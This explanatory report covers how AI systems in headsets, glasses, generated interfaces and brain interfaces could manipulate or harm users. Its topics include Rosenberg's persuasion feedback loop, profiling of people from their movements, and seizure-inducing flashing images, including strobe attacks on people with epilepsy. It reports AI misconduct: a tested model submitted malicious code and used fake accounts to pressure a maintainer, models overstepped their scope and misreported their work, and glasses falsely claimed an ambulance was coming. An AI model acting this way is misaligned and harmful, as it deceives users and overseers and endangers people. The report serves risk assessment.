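# Immersive interfaces as an attack surface: how an AI could manipulate or harm its users through screens, headsets and brain interfaces

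## Displays, headsets and brain interfaces: the basics

An immersive interface is a device that surrounds a person with computer-generated sights and sounds, or mixes them into the person's real surroundings. Such devices are commonly called extended reality (XR), which includes virtual reality (VR), where a headset replaces the wearer's view of the room, and augmented and mixed reality (AR and MR), where a display adds virtual objects to the real view. For most of their history, these devices showed content that human programmers and artists had prepared. Now they come with AI assistants, and on ordinary screens AI systems have begun to generate whole pages on the spot, including the buttons. An AI that controls so much of what people see could mislead them or steer their choices and where they walk. In the worst case it could injure them, for instance by showing flashing images that trigger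 seizures in people prone to them.

### From the monitor to the implant

How far an AI could manipulate or harm a user through an interface depends first on the hardware. A flat screen controls only part of the visual field. A 27-inch monitor at a distance of 60 centimetres spans about 60 degrees from corner to corner, while a person's two eyes together take in roughly 200 degrees from side to side. The user can still see the rest of the room, so anyone who doubts the screen can turn away from it or check its clock against the one on the wall. A colleague in the room may also notice that the figures on the screen look wrong.

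A closed VR headset covers more of the wearer's senses than an ordinary screen does, though less than people tend to assume. Many consumer models show a picture about 100 degrees wide. The black plastic around the picture is a bigger difference than its width, because it blocks the view of the room. Sensors track the head and the software redraws the scene for each new angle, so turning away only shows more of the same scene. Speakers near the ears supply the sound. The headset does not supply the sense of balance or most of the sense of touch, and the wearer still stands on the real floor.

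Some headsets also cover the eyes but use outside cameras to show the wearer live video of the room. Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 work like this. The wearer can walk about and talk to people, and easily forgets that the room is on a screen. Every pixel passes through a computer first, and software that controls the video can remove objects from the view as well as add them. The operating system normally draws the camera picture itself and lets apps place things on top, which restricts the apps but not whoever controls the operating system.

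Display glasses let the room's own light through. One current example is the Aura, which the glasses maker XREAL developed with Google and the chip company Qualcomm. Izadi (2026), in *XREAL AURA*, introduces it for Google as the first wired glasses to run Android XR, Google's operating system for such devices. Sood (2026), in *XREAL Aura brings Android XR and Gemini to your eyes*, gives a starting price of $1,099, a 70-degree field of view and shipments from mid-November. A wearer with several virtual windows open can still see the keyboard or notice somebody trying to get their attention. Transparent lenses like these can add light to a scene but cannot remove it from one chosen spot, so they can cover a street sign with something bright but cannot cleanly erase it. The Aura also has electrochromic dimming, which darkens the lenses when the wearer wants fewer distractions, so whoever controls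 the dimming can make the glasses more like a closed headset.

Some smart glasses have no display. Rutherford (2026) tried one such pair, the first glasses on Google's own platform with its AI model, Gemini, in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance*. They start at $395 and reach shops on December 10, according to AndroidGuys' *Google’s Gemini Glasses Start at $395* (2026). An assistant that only talks can tell wearers something false, but it can't change what they see, which may contradict it.

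A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads brain signals, stimulates the brain, or does both, and it does not fit well on a scale of how much of the user's view a device fills. In a BCI that only reads, electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull pick up electrical activity, software translates it into a cursor movement or a word, and the person sees the result on an ordinary screen. The software does not control the person's perception, but it does control what they say and do through the device. If it outputs a word the person did not mean, other people receive that word. A BCI that stimulates acts on the nervous system, so the person cannot avoid its effects by looking away from a screen, and an implant cannot be taken off like a headset.

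The effect of immersion on risk is clearest in closed headsets. *Detecting framerate-oriented cyber attacks on user experience in virtual reality* (Odeleye, Loukas and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes immersion from presence. Immersion comes from the equipment, which feeds artificial stimuli to the senses and isolates the user from the real world. Presence is the psychological feeling of being there. People who feel present still know that the scene is virtual, but they respond to virtual things as they would to real ones, so this knowledge protects them less than one would hope. They also can't look away as they could from a flat screen, because the picture follows the head and the room is out of sight. Odeleye and colleagues compare the wearer to a ship steering by a false GPS signal, because both rely on data they can't independently check. Taking the headset off ends the exposure. Odeleye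 and colleagues call this the reasonable response to an attack, but they treat it as an assumption that people would know to do it in time.

### Three degrees of display control

Display control is the power to decide what a device shows. An AI can have a little of this power or nearly all of it, and a buyer cannot tell how much from the label "AI-powered."

At the lowest degree, the AI supplies content to an app that people designed. A chatbot writes an answer, and the app prints it in a fixed window with a fixed menu and stop button. Most AI products still work this way. On the Aura, a wearer who is repairing something can share the view with Gemini and ask it to point out the part that the instructions refer to. Gemini might highlight the wrong part, but human designers laid out the surrounding windows and menus. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) uses the term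 "templated UI" for a slightly freer arrangement, in which a model chooses interactive widgets from a fixed library and fills them in. The model picks the map or the flight table and the values in it, but a designer has at least seen every widget.

At the next level, the AI generates the whole interface. Leviathan and colleagues at Google Research built a system in which the model answers a request by writing a complete web page, with text, images, controls and working code. A few lightweight programs repair common errors, and the user's browser then displays the page without anyone reviewing it first.

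In a test using 92 requests from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, human raters preferred the generated page to an ordinary formatted chatbot answer 82.8% of the time. Against pages that paid web developers had built for the same requests, the generated page won 35.3% of comparisons, lost 50% and tied the rest. Raters saw finished pages, so the minute or two that generation often took did not affect their choices. Their preferences also don't show whether a page was accurate or fair to its reader. Technical errors are mostly no longer an obstacle. With an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% of outputs contained errors, and with Gemini 3 none did.

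Products followed within months. *Google's Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google Search, can build interactive tools inside the search page. In October, OpenAI launched its GPT-6 model worldwide in ChatGPT, with a feature named Intelligent UI. According to *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala), the feature mixes text with graphics, buttons, forms and charts to suit the question, the model can build calculators and games, and users on the free plan get it too.

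These generated interfaces appear inside a browser tab or an app window. The AI does not draw the address bar or the button that closes the window, so a suspicious user can still reach both. An immersive app can fill the wearer's whole view, which may leave no visible frame around it. Google and OpenAI launched their features for ordinary screens, and having an AI compose an immersive scene live would be a further step. But the Aura runs ordinary Android apps, so it can presumably already show a generated page as one window among several.

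The highest degree is an AI that can change the device itself, both its system settings and its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. Settings include brightness and the function that warns a VR wearer about a nearby wall. The evidence from products is indirect. Some AI models can operate a computer by reading the screen and working the pointer and keyboard, and *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as state-of-the-art at this. It is fair to infer that such a model could change a laptop's settings, unless the operating system blocks it or asks a human to confirm. On a headset, this depends on whether the maker gives an agent access to the menus. Firmware is harder to change because manufacturers usually build their devices to reject any update that lacks the company's cryptographic signature. An AI would need the signing key, the company's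 cooperation or a flaw in the signature check.

How much control an AI has over a headset can matter more than how capable it is. A mediocre AI with access to system settings can switch off the wall warning itself, while a brilliant one that can only fill a text box would have to persuade the wearer to do it.

### Who or what is behind the harm

In the most familiar case, an outside attacker breaks into the device, the app or the network and takes over what the wearer sees. Odeleye and colleagues argue that headsets make this worse because they hide cues that might reveal tampering, such as an unfamiliar device plugged into the computer or a browser that jumps to another site. The standard defences are encryption, login checks and software updates. An attacker can also use an AI assistant by planting text where the assistant will read it. The assistant then follows the text as though its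 user had typed it, carrying out the attacker's aim rather than one of its own.

A company that runs an AI could direct it against its own users without any break-in. A shopping assistant could hide the cheaper product. A game could detect when a player tends to give in, and make its offers then. Generated interfaces make this easy. Leviathan and colleagues changed the colours, fonts, icons and generated pictures on the pages their system produced by making small edits to its written instructions. A company could add an instruction there to make the refusal button hard to find, though a given model might not obey it. Encryption doesn't protect users from the company, which holds the keys, so protection has to come from outside inspection and law.

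Even a well-meaning company has trouble knowing what its AI displays. Wu (2026) points out in *GUIDE* that designers cannot directly specify or see every interface a generative system may produce. Wu proposes a tool that learns from designers' corrections and scores how well new screens conform. Twelve practitioners who tried it found it effective and usable. That work focuses on design intent and brand identity. Safety is harder to check, because a misleading page may have no visible error like a wrong logo.

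An AI might also act on aims of its own, which neither its maker nor its user chose. Training shapes a model by rewarding some behaviour, and the reward is usually a rough stand-in for what the company wants. A model rewarded for long sessions could learn to keep people in the headset, even though the company wanted satisfied customers and the wearer wanted to stop. The model needs no malice or awareness to do this. Login checks do not prevent it, because the AI is already inside the system, and neither do the company's good intentions. The defence has to be a limit that the AI cannot alter. This case can blur into the previous one if the company notices the long sessions, likes the revenue and leaves the model alone, because the company has then adopted the model's aim.

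An interface can harm a user by accident. Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge that generated pages sometimes contain coding errors, and a flicker caused by a bug is as dangerous to a person with photosensitive epilepsy as a deliberate one.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Much of what an AI could do to a wearer involves no physical danger, and plenty of it is legitimate. Persuasion changes a person's mind with reasons they can see and weigh. A friend is persuading you when they recommend the earlier bus because the later one missed the connection twice last week.

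Deception means causing a false belief because it serves the deceiver's ends. A car dealer who winds back the odometer deceives the buyer without saying a word. This definition can cover an AI whose false displays persist because they get results. It leaves open whether an AI can intend anything the way a car dealer does.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing their judgement. Rolling back a car's odometer deceives the buyer, but manipulation doesn't require falsehood. Supermarkets put sweets beside the checkout at a small child's eye level. The price and label are accurate, but the placement works because a tired parent with a pleading child and a queue behind them finds it hard to weigh reasons.

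One rough test is whether the influence would still work if the person saw exactly how it was done. The test gives the right answer for the friend's advice about the bus, which would still work, and for the odometer, which would not. It does worse with the sweets, since most parents know why the sweets are there and buy them anyway. Displays very easily produce cases like the sweets. Suppose a pair of glasses draws a bright arrow to one café and leaves the café next door unmarked. Nothing about the arrow is false. If it is labelled "sponsored" and the wearer can switch it off, it is a familiar kind of advertising. The same arrow is manipulation if the AI has learned what time of day this wearer tends to give in and shows it only then.

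## Listing what an AI can show, sense and change

The first step in judging a device is to list the outputs through which the AI can reach the wearer, the sensors that supply it with data and the settings it can change. For example, any pair of display glasses can draw an arrow to a café, but to draw it only at the hour when a particular wearer tends to give in, the AI also needs a record of what that wearer did on other days. An assessor can find out whether the AI has such a record before anyone puts the glasses on.

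### Outputs, sensors and settings

The outputs are image, sound, vibration and, in a few devices, electrical stimulation. Vibration usually comes from the controllers in the wearer's hands. Electrical stimulation comes mostly from implants, such as neurostimulators that treat patients by sending electrical pulses to the nervous system. Each entry should give an extent as well as a name, because "image" can mean a line of text in one corner or everything the wearer sees.

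A crude picture is weak evidence that a device is harmless. Rosenberg (2026) argues in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* that people accept a virtual object as part of the room when sight, sound and touch agree, whatever the quality of the image. Dim furniture in a dark room still seems real, but a virtual table stops seeming real when somebody's leg goes through it. Research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in the early 1990s found that a delay of 70 milliseconds between the senses could spoil the effect. An assessor should therefore note both how sharp the picture is and whether the AI can synchronize sound and vibration with it.

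Eye-tracking cameras in a headset measure where the wearer looks and how wide the pupils are. Some headsets also have cameras pointed at the face, so that an avatar can copy the wearer's smile. Microphones pick up the voices of the wearer and anyone nearby. Location comes from satellite signals, a paired phone or matching the camera picture to a stored map. Movement is the only kind of data that nearly every headset collects. According to Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, a typical system records the position and orientation of the head and both hands as 18 numbers, between 60 and 144 times a second.

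An AI cannot always use every sensor in the device. Apple's Vision Pro, for example, gives an app the wearer's selection but not the eye movements that led to it. Data can also travel further than the wearer expects. Nair and colleagues trace movement data from the headset to the app, then to the game company's server, and then to the other players' devices, which need it to draw the wearer's avatar. Everyone who receives the data along this route can analyse it.

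It can be hard for users to find out where their data goes. In September and October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority tested six pairs of AI camera glasses on sale in the Netherlands. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026) reports that every AI feature tested processed data on external servers, mostly outside the European Union, and that the makers did not tell users which AI models or companies handled the data. One pair sent traffic to a server in China, although the app's privacy statement named Singapore.

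Settings include brightness, permissions and the boundary system, which warns wearers when they get close to a wall. They need their own part of the inventory because changing one can remove a protection without showing the wearer anything unusual. Permissions matter most because an AI that can give itself access to the microphone can make the list of sensors out of date. A software update can do the same, so somebody has to redo the inventory after each one. The inventory is more useful if it also records which changes need a human's confirmation and which the wearer would notice.

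All of this should come from tests on the device itself. The makers of the Dutch camera glasses had said that the glasses should not be able to record once something covers the recording light. When the AP covered the lights, five of the six pairs kept recording.

### Rosenberg's feedback loop

Entries that look harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. An AI with a goal can use an output and a sensor to form a feedback loop, in which it influences a person, measures the reaction and adjusts its next attempt. Rosenberg, who developed one of the first augmented reality systems, calls the danger from such loops the "AI Manipulation Problem". He explains it through control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a machine or process at a chosen target.

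A thermostat is his model. The owner of a house sets a temperature. A thermometer measures the air, the thermostat turns the heater on when the house is too cold and off when it is too warm, and the house stays close to the target. In Rosenberg's version a person takes the place of the house. The target is no longer a temperature but an "influence objective", such as getting the wearer to enter a certain shop and buy a certain product. Cameras, microphones, eye trackers and perhaps heart-rate monitors do the thermometer's job. Generative AI does the thermostat's, and instead of switching a heater it alters what the wearer sees and hears, including what virtual characters say. The system then runs through four steps:

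1. It directs some influence at an individual user.
2. It detects how the user reacts.
3. It adjusts its tactics to fit the reaction.
4. It repeats these steps to get as close as it can to the objective.

Rosenberg's main example takes place in a coffeehouse. A man in AR glasses wants to buy a car, and a sponsor has paid the company that runs the glasses for the right to target him. While he looks the other way, the system places a simulated couple at the next table. They chat about nothing in particular, loudly enough for him to overhear. The system watches his gaze and face for signs that he is listening, such as a slight smile at a joke. Once he is, the couple start saying how happy they are with the car they just bought. The system then uses his reactions to steer their conversation, without him saying anything. If he pays closer attention when they mention the engine, they talk more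 about performance. If his attention drops when they get to the sound system, they change the subject.

A loop can also run without any false claims. Rosenberg describes a shop where the aisles with expensive goods appear slightly brighter to a customer whom the system has profiled as able to afford them. Over months, the platform would learn which tactics work on that customer, who would learn little in return because the platform can present a different character every time.

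In his chapter, Rosenberg argues that a loop of this kind is feasible, but he reports no experiment in which one changed anybody's mind or spending, so how well it would work is unknown from his account. His description of the hardware stops around the beginning of 2025. Some of what he expected, such as glasses running Google's Android XR, has since gone on sale, but the persuasive effect he expected from them is still a prediction.

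The thermostat comparison also makes the task look easier than it is. A thermometer measures what the owner wants to control, but a smile may mean that the man liked the joke and has no interest in the car, and pupils respond to light, including light from the display. No remark about an engine makes a listener want the car as reliably as a heater warms a house. The scene would also be hard to display. Transparent lenses only add light, so the couple might look translucent against a sunny window, and few people wear a closed headset to a coffeehouse.

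These objections apply more to the full scene than to simpler versions of it. A voice in an earpiece needs no photorealistic couple, and a chatbot can detect hesitation from a slow reply. Researchers have measured how well AI persuades people in conversation, but those measurements don't show whether live readings of the face make it more persuasive. For the inventory, an assessor can use the four steps as a search list, looking for an output aimed at one person, a signal that reveals the person's reaction, a component that adjusts the output and a goal that somebody has set. Rosenberg would prohibit loops that optimise persuasion in real time.

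### Identifying and profiling people by their movements

Experiments do support the sensing half of the loop. A study by Nair and colleagues, including Rosenberg, was by far the largest of its kind when it appeared. It used recordings from Beat Saber, a VR game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. To appear on a certain public leaderboard, players install an extension that uploads a recording of every round, which gave the researchers more than 2.5 million recordings of 55,541 people in over 40 countries.

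Nair and colleagues trained a model on about five minutes of movement per person, then tested it on recordings from other sessions so that it could not rely on where in a room somebody had stood that day. The model picked the right player out of the whole pool 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of head and hand movement, and 73.20% of the time from 10 seconds. In an earlier laboratory study with 511 people, another team had reached 95% with five minutes of data. Nair and colleagues point out that fixed traits such as height can distinguish a few hundred people, but distinguishing 50,000 requires differences in how they move.

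Everyone played Beat Saber, and the model also used the type, position and timing of the blocks, so it compared people doing much the same thing. It might not recognise the same person walking through a virtual museum. It was also trained on earlier recordings of every player it had to identify, and it could not identify someone whose recordings it did not have. But it can link a new session to an old one, which is enough to undermine a new account opened for privacy.

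Profiling means inferring facts about people from their movements, whether or not anyone knows who they are. *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (2023) describes a 1977 experiment in which viewers guessed a person's gender with up to 63% accuracy from only points of light attached to the moving body. That experiment tracked eight points. A basic headset tracks three, which is still enough to reveal a good deal. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) summarizes a study of 1,006 VR users in which researchers inferred more than 40 personal attributes, including background, habits and health, from motion alone.

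*Truth in Motion* (2023) reports that the traits inferred from people playing a rhythm game included substance use and mental and physical disabilities. It describes the accuracy for substance use as statistically significant, which means the inferences beat chance but could still often be wrong about a given person. Scores for simpler traits vary widely. *VR ProfiLens* (2026) tested data from consumer VR apps and measured success by F1, a score that reaches 100% only if a classifier finds every member of a group and includes nobody by mistake. For gender, body motion gave scores from 65% to 94%, and data from the joints of the hand gave 73% to 87%. Guessing would score about 50% if half the users were women, so the lowest of these scores is only modestly better than guessing, while the highest is much better.

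*Truth in Motion* also describes an escape-room game whose designers built each puzzle to make players reveal something about themselves without noticing. A few minutes of play revealed more than 25 attributes. This complicates the inventory because what an AI shows can affect what it learns. An AI that composes scenes could use them to provoke revealing responses, and so learn about a wearer even if it has few sensors.

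Refusing permission protects users less here than it would with a camera or microphone. A headset needs head tracking to work, so it will always produce movement data, though not everyone who receives the data needs the raw version. *Deep Motion Masking* proposes altering the data so that it no longer identifies the person but an app can still use it. An assessor can sensibly assume that any AI with raw movement data may be able to tell returning users apart and guess their age, gender and perhaps health, even if the device has no eye tracker.

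### Capability, access and conduct

An inventory establishes what an AI has access to. Whether the AI would cause a particular harm also depends on its ability and inclination to do so. People often confuse access, ability and inclination, for instance when they infer that a device is dangerous because the model is intelligent, or safe because the model is polite.

Whether an AI is capable of causing harm depends on the harm. Practically any AI that can reach a setting can change it. Steering a conversation by reading the listener's pupils is much harder, and an assessor may reasonably conclude that the AI can't do it yet. Such conclusions go out of date quickly, because models improve every few months while people keep a headset for years.

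Access changes more slowly, and the maker of the device can decide most of it. But security flaws may also give strangers access, and an honest assistant is little protection against that. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) found flaws in several of the glasses it tested that could let someone nearby connect without permission, view recordings or operate the camera.

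Conduct is the hardest of the three to judge, and recent evidence gives little reason to assume it will be good. In July 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer declined, and nobody came to harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the conditions were deliberately permissive. The model had access to the open internet, and the testers had switched off some safety filters that are normally on.

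In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study of why it had happened. They put the model into simulated copies of the original test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers asked those questions separately, as Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out, so the model did not receive a warning and then continue in every trial. Once an attack was under way, the model rarely stopped. It stopped spontaneously 2% of the time in Anthropic's replays from the middle or later stages, and 5% of the time in a separate test with added evidence that the targets were real.

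None of this involved a headset, and the percentages do not predict how often an assistant would mistreat someone wearing one. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, and two of their findings also apply to headsets. An assessor learns little about what a model will do by asking it whether an action is wrong. And the mistake that Mythos 5 made would be easier to make in a virtual world, where some of the people really are simulated.

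Developers' own tests support this. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to the user. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Milwaukee Sun) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception than its predecessor and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. A developer's tests can stop a product before it reaches users, but problems with scope and honesty persisted in this flagship model almost until its planned launch in October, and buyers have to rely on the developer to find them.

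A model can also injure someone without overstepping any instruction. The AP tested two of the six pairs of glasses in mock emergencies and other situations where safety was at stake. When a user asked for advice on resuscitating somebody, one pair answered several times that an ambulance was on its way, though nobody had called one. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) points out that the user may then see no need to call 112, the emergency number. The glasses also made mistakes when reading medicine leaflets and interpreting extreme weather warnings.

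In November the AP advised consumers not to buy such glasses for general use for now, although it sees value in them for people with poor sight or limited literacy. It tested only two pairs in such depth and its report does not name the brands, so a shopper can't tell which product failed. The ambulance case still shows that a lethal error can require only a false sentence spoken by an AI the wearer trusts. No sponsor or attacker stood to gain from it, so the question about conduct must be whether the system would produce the harmful output for any reason, including error.

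### A worked example: directions through a station

Suppose a railway company wants to offer a walking-directions assistant in a mixed-reality headset that shows the surroundings through cameras. The assistant leads travellers from the station entrance to their platform, past shops, stairs and lifts. The table lists the capabilities the assistant could use, whether it needs each one, and what could go wrong with each.

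| Part | Item | Needed for directions? | What the access would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Arrows on the floor | Yes | A detour past a shop that pays for visitors |
| Output | Labels over the camera view | Yes, beside doors and platforms | A label that covers a warning sign |
| Output | Spoken directions | Yes | A false statement about a lift or a departure |
| Output | Vibration | Optional | Nudges to hurry or turn, without explanation |
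| Sensor | Position and head movement | Yes | A record of which detours a traveller accepts; profiling |
| Sensor | Outward cameras | Yes, to find the way and spot obstacles | Recordings of bystanders |
| Sensor | Microphone | Only while the traveller asks something | Overheard phone calls |
| Sensor | Gaze, pupils and face | No | Offers timed to moments of interest |
| Setting | Brightness | No | A view too dim or too harsh to walk by |
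| Setting | Boundary system | No | No warning before an obstacle |
| Setting | Permissions | No | Everything that the company refused above |

The bottom rows are easy to decide. The assistant doesn't need the settings, so the company can withhold them without judging the model's character. It can withhold data on the user's gaze, pupils and face for the same reason.

The detour is harder to prevent, because any route planner can produce one and the assistant has to draw arrows to do its job. Prevention therefore depends on the assistant's conduct, which here is shaped largely by money. If the company takes a commission from the shops, or trains the assistant on how much travellers spend, it creates an incentive to lengthen the walk. An outsider could test for this by comparing the assistant's routes with the shortest safe ones, and by checking whether travellers with different histories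 get different routes.

Withholding the eye tracker doesn't break the feedback loop either. The assistant can still detect from the traveller's position whether he followed the arrow into the bakery, and it can use that the next time he passes through. This loop has all four of Rosenberg's steps, though it is slower than the one in the coffeehouse and gives the assistant less information from each attempt. Deleting each traveller's route at the end of the walk would weaken the loop more than disabling another sensor would, provided the assistant cannot recognise him by his movements when he returns.

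Making a false statement requires the least access. If the assistant says that a lift works when it doesn't, a traveller in a wheelchair may miss the train, or be stuck on the wrong level in a fire. The AP's tests suggest that such an error is plausible. Giving the assistant fewer sensors could make this error more likely, because without the outward cameras it cannot see the notice taped to the lift door.

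## Seizures caused by screens: accidents and deliberate attacks

Flashing images can injure some people directly, whereas a false statement about a lift harms a traveller only if the traveller believes it and acts on it. Broadcasters and advertisers have accidentally caused such injuries for decades, and since 2008 strangers have also used flashing images to deliberately hurt people with epilepsy.

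### How a picture can set off a seizure

Flashing light or certain visual patterns can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) describes two conditions for such a seizure to start. The picture has to excite a large enough group of neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, and those neurons have to fire in rhythm, which regular flashing makes them do. Most people's brains keep this rhythmic firing from spreading, but that protection may be impaired in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Each part of the visual field has its own area of cortex, so a picture that covers more of the view excites more of the brain. A headset usually covers far more of the view than a television across the room.

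About 3% of people with epilepsy are photosensitive, according to CyberScoop's *Seizure-triggering attack is stark example of how social media can be weaponized*. That would be 1.5 million people, based on the estimate of around 50 million people with epilepsy worldwide in *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026). Jordan and Vanderheiden cite a common estimate of one person in 4,000, which gives about two million worldwide. At that rate, about 250 of a headset's million users would be photosensitive. The number would probably be higher if the headset sold mainly to teenagers, because photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25. It is also 1.5 to 2 times as common in females as in males, and most people do not outgrow it.

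Some people at risk don't know it. Doctors test for photosensitivity by recording brain activity while a lamp flashes, but they seldom test people without a reason to suspect it. Estimates of how many people would show an abnormal response range from 0.3% to 8% of the population, though not all of them have photosensitive epilepsy. People without a diagnosis may also be more vulnerable because they go untreated. *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials* (2025) notes that some patients, particularly untreated ones, react to a wider range of flashing than others.

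Looking away is not a reliable defence. Jordan and Vanderheiden point out that people need at least 160 milliseconds to react to something they see, and by then a video at 60 frames a second has already shown nine frames.

How badly a seizure injures someone depends partly on where it happens. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for one of the victims described below, told CyberScoop that a seizure is "highly likely to be fatal" in a person who is driving, operating equipment or standing where they could fall a long way. He was arguing a case and may have overstated the odds, but falls are a real danger, including for people in closed headsets, who are often standing among furniture they can't see.

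The after-effects can last much longer than the seizure. The New Statesman interviewed Lizzie Huxley-Jones, a book blogger who had a seizure lasting a few minutes after looking at a flashing GIF (a short looping animation) of cats on Twitter. For the next eleven days she twitched and had trouble moving and recalling words, and at one point she could not remember how to make a sandwich. Whoever posted the GIF meant no harm and deleted it when she and her friends asked. Her seizures are non-epileptic, and the neurologist Ley Sander told the magazine that it is "very hard to say" whether GIFs can trigger that kind, so the GIF may not have caused this one.

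### Accidents in broadcasting, advertising and cinema

On 16 December 1997, Japanese television stations broadcast an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which an explosion filled the screen with rapidly flashing colours. Ambulances took 685 viewers, most of them children, to hospital. Many recovered on the way, and hospitals admitted 208.

A much larger figure, of more than 12,000 children with some sign of illness, appeared later. Radford and Bartholomew concluded in *Pokémon Contagion* that photosensitive epilepsy accounted for only a minuscule fraction of these cases. They attributed most of the outbreak to mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety spreads real symptoms through a group without a physical cause. They argued that dramatic news reports about a fairly small number of genuine seizures caused the anxiety. But anxiety may not explain every later case. Jordan and Vanderheiden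 report that news programmes showed the clip again that evening and that more people then sought medical help, so some of those people may have reacted to the flashing itself.

In *A comparison survey of seizures and other symptoms of Pokemon phenomenon*, Furusho, Suzuki and colleagues (2002) estimated how common the symptoms were by giving questionnaires to families who had come to 14 children's clinics for other reasons. Of the roughly 1,100 children who had watched the programme, 6.1% had symptoms of some kind, and ten (0.9%) had a seizure. The other symptoms were more like motion sickness. The seizure figure is too high to apply to the whole audience. About 4.6 million households were watching, so if just one child in each had faced a 0.9% risk, there would have been some 41,000 seizures, sixty times the number of people taken to hospital by ambulance. Families with an affected child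 were probably more willing to fill in the form.

In the survey, affected children were more likely to have concentrated on the programme, sat close to the screen and watched in a room that was not brightly lit. A closed headset nearly reproduces all three conditions, since it fills much of the view, shuts out the room's light and leaves little else to look at. Families answered after the incident had become famous, so what they had heard may have affected their memories, but the pattern fits what Jordan and Vanderheiden describe about picture size.

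Doctors who followed 103 of the patients for three years found that only 25 had ever had a seizure before the broadcast. Most of the others would have had no reason to think that a notice telling people with epilepsy not to watch applied to them.

TV Tokyo, which broadcast the programme, apologised, took the series off the air for about four months and never showed the episode again. Japanese broadcasters then adopted guidelines on flashing images. Britain had already introduced its own after a 1993 advertisement for Pot Noodle, an instant snack, caused seizures in at least three people. These rules made accidents rarer but did not end them. Jordan and Vanderheiden counted 30 television broadcasts between 2005 and 2021 that Ofcom, the British regulator, found to have exceeded its limits. Viewers submitted 80% of the complaints that started those investigations, so the regulator mostly learned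 of dangerous broadcasts after people had watched them.

A similar mistake occurred in online advertising in July 2015, when Twitter promoted new musicians with looping six-second clips of bright, flashing colours, made with its own video service, Vine. *Twitter pulls Vine ad after criticism from an epilepsy charity* (Daly, 2015) reports that the charity Epilepsy Action called the campaign dangerous and that Twitter withdrew it. By then the clips had been online for 18 hours, according to International Business Times' *Twitter Removes Flashing Vine Ads After Criticism From Epilepsy Charity*. The coverage reports no actual seizures. A British rule already required advertisers to avoid effects likely to harm people with photosensitive epilepsy, but evidently nobody applied it before the clips went out. The Advertising Standards Authority cited the rule in a statement to the BBC, which Netimperative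 reprinted.

The most recent complaints concern a scene with many lightning strikes in Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey*, which cinemagoers warned each other about in July 2026. *The Odyssey Has A Scene That Is Giving People Headaches* (Shepard, 2026) collects accounts of headaches and of people shielding their eyes, but none of a seizure. Some cinemas reportedly put up warnings, although the one Shepard visited did not. Shepard had not noticed the flashing, but a friend at the same screening had to look away. Someone who checks a scene by watching it can therefore miss a hazard to other viewers.

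### The first attacks and the Eichenwald cases

In late March 2008, unknown people posted flashing animations to a support forum run by the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. Wilson's *Hackers Attack Epilepsy Site* relays the foundation's report of severe migraines and near-seizure reactions, and Government Technology's *Using the Internet to Physically Harm* also reports full seizures. A foundation official quoted in HotHardware's *Hackers Assault Epilepsy Patients via Computer* knew of "only a handful" of people affected, but thought others might not be reporting reactions because they were staying away from the forum.

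The foundation closed the forum briefly to remove the posts. It then stopped members from posting animated images or direct links to other sites and had moderators watch the forum around the clock, as HCPLive reported. The FBI opened an investigation. Government Technology objected to the word "hackers", which much of the press used, because the attack took little or no computer skill and practically anyone could post on the message board.

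The next well-known attack targeted one person, Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist who had written a book about his epilepsy and was a prominent critic of Donald Trump. In December 2016, he opened a Twitter message in his home office in Dallas and saw a strobing image with the words "You deserve a seizure for your posts". NBC DFW reported that the seizure that followed lasted eight minutes. His wife found him and called an ambulance. *Hackers Targeted Epilepsy Foundation With Strobe Lights Aiming to Induce Seizures* (Samsel, 2019) reports that Eichenwald believed he would have died if she had not come quickly.

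According to Courthouse News's summary of Eichenwald's legal complaint, a higher dose of medication severely affected his thinking and movement, and he spent a Christmas sedated. Three years after the attack, Lieberman told CyberScoop that Eichenwald still had impaired use of his limbs, was prone to falls and could not drive. Both accounts come from one side of a lawsuit that never went to trial.

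Police traced the message to John Rayne Rivello, a former US Marine in Maryland. The evidence of intent was unusually clear. According to IBTimes UK, his Twitter account held private messages that read "I know he has epilepsy" and "let's see if he dies", and investigators found a doctored copy of Eichenwald's Wikipedia page with a false date of death.

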